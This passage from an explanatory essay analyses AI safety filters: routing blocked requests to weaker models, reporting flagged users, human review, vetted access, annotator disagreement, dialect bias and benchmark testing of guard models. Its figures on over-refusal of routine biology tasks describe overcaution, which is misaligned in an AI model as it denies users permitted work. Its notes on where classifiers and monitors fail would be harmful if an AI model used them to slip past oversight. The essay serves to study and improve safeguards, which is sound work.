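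Both points have some merit. Anthropic's virus-shell test is public evidence of ability, but the company says it covers the simplest viral trait to predict, and it doesn't measure how much help a weapon builder would get. A blocked researcher can still use Opus 5, so a false positive takes away the other model's advantage over Opus 5 rather than a whole line of research.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

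The choice of response changes both harms in the rule. Passing a request to a weaker model gives harmless users most of what they wanted and dangerous users less. Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passed to it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Suppose an answer from the strong model to a harmful request does 10,000 units of damage, and the weaker model's answer does 1% as much, or 100. A harmless user loses 1 unit by getting the weaker model and 5 by getting a refusal. The expected losses are then as follows.

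| Probability of harm | Strong model answers | Weaker model answers | Refusal | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | strong model |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.1 | 5.0 | weaker model |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10.9 | 4.5 | refusal |

Switching to the weaker model becomes better than answering normally once the probability that a message is harmful reaches about 0.01%, and refusing becomes the best response at about 3.8%. If refusal were the only alternative to answering, the threshold would be 0.05%. A mild response therefore makes it sensible to flag more messages, which helps explain how Anthropic could justify such broad filters.

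Several details affect how mild the response is. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users of Fable 5 and 5.1 see a notice, and that the conversation then stays with Opus until they switch back. If the original request is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger the filter again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can set them off without typing anything suspicious. Developers who build on the model have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, their users get no answer when a filter is triggered. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to deter coordinated attacks on the filters.

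The approach also requires a fallback model that is much worse at the dangerous tasks and nearly as good at everything else. Such a model becomes harder to find as the cheaper models improve. In a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Anthropic still sends Fable 5.2's blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, presumably for this reason.

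### Flagged, but not reported

The opposite error can happen even when a filter works. OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not told the police. After the shooting, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, told the company to strengthen its safeguards, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). The Canadian authorities also asked it to review cases it had already flagged and report the ones that mattered to the police.

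A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome, because the account had already crossed the threshold for a flag. The flag did not lead to a report, which needs a separate threshold. Wrongly losing a chatbot account is an inconvenience, but someone whom a company wrongly reports as a possible killer may face armed officers at the door and a lasting police record.

Reporting also helps only if the police can do something with the information. If a report prevents the harm with probability e, its benefit shrinks to p × e × C_FN, and the threshold becomes

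p > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people planning an attack. A closer review picks out 200 accounts, including six of the ten. In this group 3% are dangerous, compared with 0.04% of the other 9,800. If an unprevented attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful report, and one in ten reports of real attackers prevents an attack, the company should report accounts that have more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. It should therefore report the 200 accounts and not the rest, even though the rest include four future attackers. Reporting everyone would include those four but add 9,796 wrongful reports, or 2,449 for each additional attacker.

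Someone who considers an attack as bad as 100,000 wrongful reports would set the threshold at 0.01% and report all 10,000 accounts. The disagreement is about values and about what the police can achieve, so better classification would make it less painful but wouldn't settle it. After an attack, the public learns about the one flagged account that the company didn't report but not about the thousands of similar accounts whose owners did nothing, so nearly all the pressure on the company is to report more.

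Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter approach to produce more wrongful flags. He told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and that no-fly lists had barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed. He said any such system needs a threshold for deciding whether a person is role-playing, discussing a fantasy or serious. He doesn't oppose monitoring in principle, but he thinks society should regulate it instead of leaving it to companies.

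### When to ask a person

A human reviewer can often tell a novelist from someone planning harm, but review takes time and money. If a review costs c and is always right, it is better than passing the message when p × C_FN is greater than c, and better than flagging it automatically when (1 − p) × C_FP is greater than c.

The second condition rules out human review for most chatbot blocks. If a review costs $2 and a harmless user would pay 50 cents to avoid an unnecessary switch to a weaker model, the company should not pay for the review at any value of p. The user would also have to wait for the reviewer. A mistaken police report might do $10,000 of damage, so a $2 review is worthwhile even for an account that is 99.9% likely to be dangerous. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which makes review less valuable, and they are least reliable when the conversation contains few clues about intent.

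Another drawback of human review is that a stranger reads private conversations. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It later developed a system in which large customers store the data and, by default, do any human review themselves.

### Verified access

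An operator can also find out more about the user instead of the message. Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in either field to apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable but with more permissive filters. Life scientists get looser biology filters, while the other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI similarly offers vetted access to security researchers and life-science organisations.

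Bayes' rule explains why the same score can justify blocking a request from the public but not one from a vetted group. Like the flag in the second section, a score multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among harmful requests than harmless ones. For example, a question about growing a virus might get a score with a likelihood ratio of 500.

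| Group | Harmful requests before the score | Probability of harm after the score | Decision at a threshold of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | flag |
| Vetted researchers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | pass |

The true difference is probably larger, because the likelihood ratio changes as well. Virologists routinely ask how to grow a virus, which few members of the public do. If harmless requests from the vetted group get high scores 50 times as often as harmless requests from the public, the likelihood ratio falls from 500 to 10, and the probability of harm falls to 0.001%.

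All of this depends on the vetting, which is itself a classification task and makes errors. If one person in a vetted group of 10,000 is malicious and sends as many requests as each of the others, all of them harmful, the group is no safer than the public in the table. Attackers have a reason to pose as researchers or steal a researcher's account. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described checking whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies, and how well it protects its information. Information protection matters because anyone who steals an account also gets its looser filters.

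The false positives in vetting are people who do legitimate work but have no institution to prove it, such as independent security researchers, or who live in a country that isn't eligible. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. A scientist elsewhere could send the same question as an American colleague, for the same harmless purpose, and get the weaker model.

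## Who decides the correct label, and do errors fall evenly on different groups?

To count a filter's decision as a miss or a false alarm, someone has to determine whether the input was really harmful. Usually a company or research group writes a policy, and people or language models use it to label each example. A filter's measured error rate is how often its decisions differ from these labels. If an annotator labels a harmless prompt "harmful", a filter that correctly passes it is charged with a miss.

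### How much do annotators agree?

When most inputs are harmless, two annotators who label almost everything "harmless" will usually agree, even if they never pick out the same harmful message. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement we would expect if both annotators had used each label as often as they did but had assigned the labels at random:

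κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example below, two annotators label two sets of 100 prompts and disagree on ten prompts in each set.

| Set | Both "harmful" | Both "harmless" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Half harmful | 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

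In the mostly harmless set, each annotator labels ten prompts "harmful", but only five prompts get that label from both. The annotators would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of prompts by chance, so their actual agreement of 90% is only 8 percentage points higher.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank annotators differently. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on replies from AI counsellors with two experts' verdicts. The model agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of replies and with the second on 80.0%, but kappa was lower for the first (0.327) than for the second (0.387). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was more likely with the first expert because that expert considered about nine in ten replies harmful.

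People agree much less on safety labels when the examples are difficult. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected difficult prompts, those to which a group of classifiers assigned a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.55 on these prompts. Their labels matched the original ones in WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training and testing guard models, on 72% of the prompts.

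Preparation helps annotators agree. For *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers labelled 1,000 chatbot answers to programming requests by how harmful they were. After discussing the definitions and adding explanations and examples, they reached kappas between 0.91 and 0.95. In *AfriGuard* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues report an average of 0.985 for prompts in ten African languages. When agreement in a language was low, they told the annotators and asked them to review their labels. A trained team can therefore apply a policy consistently, but another team with a different policy might choose other labels.

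Language models also disagree about labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples in a common safety dataset. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 for pairs of automated safety judges. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed less with human annotators on ambiguous prompts (kappa 0.56) than on harmful instructions (kappa 0.71).

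### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose a filter is right with probability a, and a random share e of the labels is wrong. The test counts a decision as correct if the filter and the label are both right or both wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect filter has a measured accuracy of 95%. A filter with a true accuracy of 98% measures 93.2%, and one with 95% measures 90.5%. The gap between the last two shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.7 because random label errors multiply the difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses this factor to argue that random errors can't explain a gap it found between two measures, but warns that errors related to a classifier's scores could enlarge a gap.

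Systematic labeling errors can also reverse the ranking of two filters. A filter that reproduced every annotator label, including the mistakes, would score 100% on this test and outscore a filter that is always right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites an audit of ten public test sets in which correcting the labels could change which model scored higher.

Label errors distort a filter's measured recall far more when harmful messages are rare. Suppose annotators label 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and get 1% of each kind wrong. They label 99 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones "harmful". A perfect filter would flag only 99 of those 1,098 messages, so its measured recall would be 9%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the annotators make each kind of mistake.

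*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, reports a review of 1,420 apparent errors on English test prompts. The reviewers attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels and considered another 2.9% ambiguous. The labels were wrong in 77% of the apparent misses, which included obvious exaggeration and harmless jokes, but in only 3% of the apparent false positives. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

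Mislabelled examples are overrepresented among a good filter's apparent errors, so this doesn't mean that half of all labels were wrong. If 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong and a filter is right 96% of the time, it makes 392 real mistakes on the correctly labelled examples. It also correctly disagrees with 192 of the 200 wrong labels, and these disagreements make up about a third of its 584 apparent errors.

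The corrected miss rate may also be too favourable. The reviewers checked only cases where the filter and the label disagreed. If the annotators labelled harmless jokes "harmful", the filter probably flagged some of those jokes too, and these false positives still count as successes. The reviewers also applied the policy that HaloGuard's developers had used to generate its training data, so some of the labels they judged wrong may have been right under another policy.

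### Misses under someone else's policy

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from this dependence on policy. They extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, covering 13 language settings, and had language models write prompts that break or respect each rule. Some prompts disguise a violation as a professional or bureaucratic inquiry. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 3% of these disguised violations and Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 4%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 72%.

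However, gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each prompt, while the models with fixed categories did not. The rules also include duties in developing and deploying AI, which fall outside the usual categories such as violence and fraud. So some of the recorded misses were probably correct under the policy the guard model's developer had chosen, though an operator bound by the local rule would still need a different filter.

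Five language models labelled the BabelSafe prompts, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those that at least four models labelled the same way. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time. Discarding disputed examples makes labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases where the policy is hardest to apply.

### Is disagreement noise or judgement?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates two sources of disagreement over labels. Some disagreement is noise from inattention or unclear guidelines, and researchers can reduce it by fixing mistakes or improving the instructions. The rest comes from people's beliefs and experiences, and the paper argues that researchers should record and study it.

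A majority vote is good at correcting random mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five annotators this rises to 94.2%. But suppose 30% of people consider a remark a slur and the other 70% consider it harmless. A panel of three random annotators will label it "harmful" 22% of the time, and a panel of 101 will almost never do so. Adding annotators makes the label more stable by outvoting the minority more often, even if the remark insults that minority.

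There is good evidence that some disagreement among annotators is systematic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely than others to label African American English as toxic and less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators' demographics influenced how they labelled posts about US elections. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" to distinguish such differences from errors like misclicks.

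The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends better guidelines if categories overlap, and giving more weight to accurate annotators if a task has a verifiable answer. If judgements differ by social group, it recommends keeping the whole distribution of labels along with information about who chose them.

Keeping the distribution of annotators' labels makes tests fairer, since a filter's label that differs from those of six annotators out of ten is less clearly wrong than one that differs from all ten. But the filter still has to block or pass each message. The operator must decide whether objections from 30% of people are enough to block a message, and whether objections from the people targeted should count for more.

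When Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested filters for Southeast Asia in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, their annotators disagreed about whether some content was safe, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers labelled content without a clear majority "sensitive". Because existing guard models have only two classes, they then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Blocking a sensitive prompt was therefore a false positive, and passing a sensitive answer was a miss. They reasoned that a chatbot can still handle a delicate prompt carefully, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently and measured different error rates. The three models whose scores they examined often rated the sensitive examples as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and none gave them middling scores.

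### When the text doesn't show the intent

Annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong about a particular user. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts requests by intent into definitely benign, definitely malicious and unclear. One of its examples of unclear intent is a dual-use request for code that would let someone back into their own account but could also open someone else's.

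Suppose 1,000 people send the same request in the same words, and ten of them want to break into another person's account. The label "harmless" is right for 990 senders and wrong for ten. More annotators wouldn't help, because they have only the same text as the filter. If a test set contains the request once, labeled "harmless", a filter that passes it makes no errors on the test but misses ten harmful requests in use.

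Many researchers avoid the problem by writing the intent into the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 tasks, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one. HaloGuard's developers trained it on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so that it couldn't rely on alarming words. Such pairs are a good test of whether a filter takes account of a stated purpose, but they can't measure how well it detects one that the user leaves out or lies about. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators had to infer intent from the prompt alone, so their labels for dual-use prompts are informed guesses.

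In its paper, OpenAI proposes training chatbots to keep their answers safe rather than to judge whether the user means well. Annotators can judge from the text how much harm an answer could do, although they may disagree about how much is acceptable.

### Identity terms and African American English

Some groups' harmless messages are more likely to resemble what a filter has learned to flag. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit examined a dataset of online comments in which those with certain identity terms were more likely to be toxic than others, as *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) explains. Suppose 10% of all training comments are toxic, but half of those containing the word "gay" are, because so many are insults. With no other evidence, a logistic regression will learn that the word multiplies the odds of toxicity by 9 and give "I am a gay man"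 a 50% probability of being toxic.

The bias in this example comes from the selection of comments and could occur even if every label were correct. Developers can fix it by adding harmless comments that contain the word. Dixon's team proposed measuring the bias with artificial test sentences. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) added a large set of real comments and measures that compare groups' scores without choosing a threshold.

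*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues that found a harder problem, in the labels themselves. In widely used hate-speech datasets, features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. More data from the same annotators would not remove this bias, and a test set with their labels would hide it. Another 2019 study found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

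False positives of this kind can also affect later models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, so new models have fewer examples of it to learn from.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave text in African American English an average score 1.8 times as high as text in Standard American English. This doesn't establish that the classifier makes more errors on African American English, because the difference could also arise if that sample contained more toxic content.

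Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Not Safe for All* by using the same content in each dialect. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five varieties of English. The table shows results for NSFW-T, an open-source text filter.

| Variety of English | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% |
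| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% |

With African American English, the filter flagged more harmful and harmless prompts alike, as it would with a lower threshold. With Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 percentage points and recall by less than five, so the filter became much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The false positive rate was about the same for Indian English as for Standard American, and it fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

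Other filters had different problems. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in Standard American English, but its recall (the share of harmful prompts it flagged) fell from 30.0% in that dialect to 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. LatentGuard's recall rose by 15 points for African American English. Kim and colleagues count this as over-flagging, although flagging a harmful prompt is correct. However, LatentGuard also flagged more harmless prompts in the dialect, and its false positive rate roughly doubled from 3.8% to 8.1%.

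Random typos that changed the prompts' numerical representation by the same amount did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to the dialects and not just to unusual text. Retraining NSFW-T with equal amounts of each variety largely removed the difference. Telling a classifier which dialect it is processing may do much less. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), this changed Arabic classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

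The main weakness of the experiment is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts. One of them describes light "comin' through da window", which few people would type into an image generator. Kim and colleagues translated the prompts back into Standard American English to check that they had kept their meaning, but this doesn't test whether the wording was natural. Real speakers' prompts could cause larger or smaller differences. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites an experiment on reasoning tasks. In that experiment, models' performance fell considerably less when fixed rules inserted dialect features than when people did the rewriting.

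### Filters outside English

Tasawong and colleagues tested about 20 models on the same prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On general safety topics, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English. OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0 in English and 78.3 in the regional languages, a larger drop than Qwen3Guard 8B's, from 94.1 to 90.6. Results were worst in Tamil and Burmese.

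Translation doesn't solve the whole problem. Even in English, the average score was about 36 points lower on requests to write content that violates local norms than on general topics. Some of this gap may come from the measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when harmful examples are rarer. They were rarer in the local-norms set because it had more "sensitive" prompts, which counted as safe. The comparison between languages doesn't have this flaw, because it used the same prompts and labels.

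Azime and colleagues tested guard models on prompts about local situations, such as fraudulent fundraising for refugees in Goma. Nearly half of the models had an F1 of at most 53.1% in African languages, close to what random guessing would achieve if half the prompts were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other models tended to flag harmless ones. Switching from one guard model to another could therefore expose the same speakers to the opposite error. Large commercial chatbots did much better at the same task.

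Commercial safeguards also made uneven errors when the researchers asked three large models to grade other chatbots' answers. Some grading requests failed or were blocked, even after up to three retries. For harmless prompts, this happened to Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 350 requests in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash graded all the answers to harmless prompts, but for harmful ones its failure rate was 5% in English and 36% in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol graded nearly everything in both, so such large gaps between languages are evidently avoidable.

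### Which errors should be equal?

Even a filter with perfect labels and plenty of data in every language can't treat groups equally by every measure. The formula for precision from the second section, solved for the false positive rate F, is

F = π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P × R

where π is the prevalence, P the precision and R the recall. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. In this example, each group sends 100,000 messages.

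| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 1,800 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 450 | 225 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.46% | 0.23% |

A harmless message from group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B. If the developer improved the filter until group A's false positive rate matched group B's, while keeping recall at 90%, precision would rise to 89% for group A and remain at 80% for group B. If the operator instead raised the threshold for group A alone, the filter would miss more of that group's harmful messages.

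Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates for two groups whose prevalence differs. Her example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups with prevalence of 50% and 30% have similar precision (73.1% and 68.5%) but false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%.

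People want different kinds of equality depending on which error hurts them. Someone who writes harmless messages in group A's dialect has reason to ask for equal false positive rates. People who receive threats want equal recall in every language used to threaten them. Human reviewers need equal precision, so that a flag is equally strong evidence whoever wrote the message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and equal miss rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look. By that reasoning, false positive rates matter more for a filter that bans accounts than for one that sends posts to a reviewer.

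*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends on which harmless messages the group sends. If group A doubled its harmless messages by adding greetings that the filter never flags, its false positive rate would halve, even though the filter treated its other messages the same as before.

The prevalence figures also come from labels. Suppose the true prevalence is 1% in both groups, but annotators have labelled 1,000 of group A's harmless messages "harmful" because of their dialect. A filter trained on these annotators' labels flags 900 of those messages and 900 of the 1,000 that are really harmful. The table would look the same, with a precision of 80% for both groups. But the filter would actually flag 1,350 of group A's harmless messages, a false positive rate of 1.4%, which is six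 times group B's. Its precision for group A would be 40%. The operator could discover this by having people who speak the dialect relabel a sample, or by testing the filter on the same content in both dialects.

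## What do tests before release show about a filter?

A filter's error rate depends on the examples used to measure it, so no single figure is its true rate. For example, the false positive rate of the image-prompt filter NSFW-T varied with the dialect of the prompts. Developers therefore run a filter on several kinds of test set before releasing it.

### Four kinds of test set

| Test set | Example | What it measures | Main weakness |
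|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | JailbreakBench | Recall | The prompts are public, so a filter may have trained on them |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | XSTest, OR-Bench | False positive rate on hard cases | Such prompts are rare in most people's conversations |
| Ordinary conversations | WildChat | False positive rate on everyday use | Very few conversations come near a dangerous topic |
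| Expert-written prompts on one subject | BioTIER | Both rates in one field | Experts are expensive, so the sets are small |

Islam and Surdeanu's best filter flagged four of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, or 1.6%. With a sample this small, the true rate for such prompts could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%. OR-Bench is far larger because language models wrote its prompts. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, is better for predicting how many users a filter will interrupt.

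In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts, which 15 experts wrote by hand and checked in three rounds. Of these, 249 are requests for the most dangerous information, which a chatbot should not give to anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which it should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, although some are close to a dangerous topic. Refusal rates across the first two groups ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while every model answered at least 75% of the harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts that models refused were close to a dangerous topic.

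BioTIER tests the whole system, so a refusal may come from the chatbot's own training or from a filter around it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI gives these results for two of its models:

| Model | Refused, of prompts it should refuse | Refused, of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
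| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards may be better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, or they may just be more cautious. A rough calculation shows that caution alone could explain Astra's higher recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, lowering Sol's threshold until it refused 4.7% of harmless prompts would raise its recall to about 86%, slightly above Astra's. The assumption is crude, and the difference between the two false positive rates amounts to only about five prompts.

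Another biology test suggests that false positives are a much bigger problem. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, paired 61 routine analyses from published research with 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. The two studies didn't test the same models or give them the same kind of work. BioTIER consists of questions, while the second study used research tasks, many with data files attached. The second study is therefore more relevant to a biologist who wants an agent to analyse sequences.

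Some comparisons report only the share of all prompts that a model refuses. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that this misranks models. Their 141 biology prompts form 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group frame the task the same way and differ only in risk: one is benign, one borderline and one dual-use. Suppose one model refuses the 47 dual-use prompts and answers the rest, while another refuses a random third of each kind. Both refuse 33% of the prompts, but only the first model's refusals depend on the risk.

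### Why scores fall on unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

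A small part of these drops comes from the higher share of harmful prompts in the new set, not from the prompts' novelty. Roughly 60% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% on both sets would have an accuracy of 87% on the public prompts and 81% on the new ones, a drop of 6 points. This difference could explain Granite Guardian's result but not Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard classified only 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it can't have flagged more than 36% of the 135 harmful ones.

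Young suspects contamination, meaning that the guard models had already been trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. But many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or academic work, which might make them harder even for a filter that had not been trained on the public datasets. Because Young's comparison changed both the novelty and the style of the prompts, it cannot separate these explanations. A better test would use new prompts that match a public set in topic, style and difficulty, and a large drop on those would point to contamination. Young's figures are also only indicative, because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not the 1,445 reported.

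Differences between policies are another reason good scores don't carry over. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers usually train and test a filter under one fixed list of forbidden categories, so the results don't show how it would do under another operator's rules. The paper proposes training a filter on one policy and testing it on others with different categories. *RePolicy* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed for prompts and answers, on six benchmarks of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. The filter's F1 scores ranged from 12.4% to 60.5%, though some of the variation may come from differences in the share of unsafe examples in each benchmark.

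Synthetic prompts cause a less visible problem. If the same language model writes the training examples and the test, a filter can do well by learning that model's habits. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk for Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers by setting aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and rewording methods not used to produce the training data. Because software put the attempts together, they test whether the filter copes with unfamiliar techniques but not whether it copes with the way real people write.

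LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open guard models on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark, which LatchBio helped create. Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the hazardous tasks but also 55% of the routine ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 24% of the hazardous tasks and 28% of the routine ones, which is no better than flagging tasks at random. With so few tasks, each percentage could be off by about 15 points.

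Llama Guard 4 applied its category for biological weapons to legitimate research 34 times and to real threats only three times. It flagged the threats mostly as "code interpreter abuse", apparently because the tasks contained scripts and data files. If so, its recall of 76% wouldn't carry over to threats in plain English. LatchBio acknowledges that these tasks are unlike the data some of the filters were trained on, and that prompt filters are only one layer of a commercial system.

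### Scores at different thresholds

Changing the threshold alone can turn a mediocre result into a good one. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that this raised the F1 of an ensemble of small neural networks from 0.77 to 0.92. If researchers tune the threshold of their own filter but run a rival at its default setting, much of the difference between the two may come from the tuning. One of the benchmarks in *GuardNet* has only 50 prompts, so moving two or three of them across the threshold noticeably changes the score. A threshold chosen because it gives the best result on those 50 prompts will probably do worse on new ones.

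The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains a milder version of this. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. The report's average scores use the result from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The following invented scores show the effect.

| | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
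| Benchmark 1 | 90 | 76 | 90 |
| Benchmark 2 | 70 | 88 | 88 |
| Average | 80 | 82 | 89 |

An operator who had to pick one mode for everything would never get the average of 89. There is still an argument for reporting it, because the benchmarks follow different policies on controversial content, and an operator who knows its own policy can pick the mode that fits. The average then estimates what well-informed operators would get, as long as they can choose correctly without the test's answers.

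Researchers can compare filters fairly by adjusting each threshold until all the filters have the same false positive rate, and then comparing recall. *Reasoning's Razor* traces this practice partly to privacy research, where some methods for detecting whether a person's data was in a training set had looked strong by average accuracy but couldn't identify a single person at a realistic threshold. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate can also reveal weaknesses that are less visible in the area under the ROC curve. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transferred probes from one language model to another. At a false positive rate of 10%, a probe built for the model it was tested on had a recall of 82.0% on one dataset, while a transferred probe had 55.4%. The gap in ROC area was smaller.

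A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a filter on a popular chatbot, but low rates are hard to measure. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors at rates of 1% and 5%, and in one setting uses 200 harmless prompts to choose the threshold. At 1%, the threshold is set to flag the two highest-scoring prompts. If we repeated this with fresh samples of 200, the actual false positive rate would usually be between 0.1% and 2.8%. To be 95% confident that a filter's rate is below 0.1%, we would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single flag.

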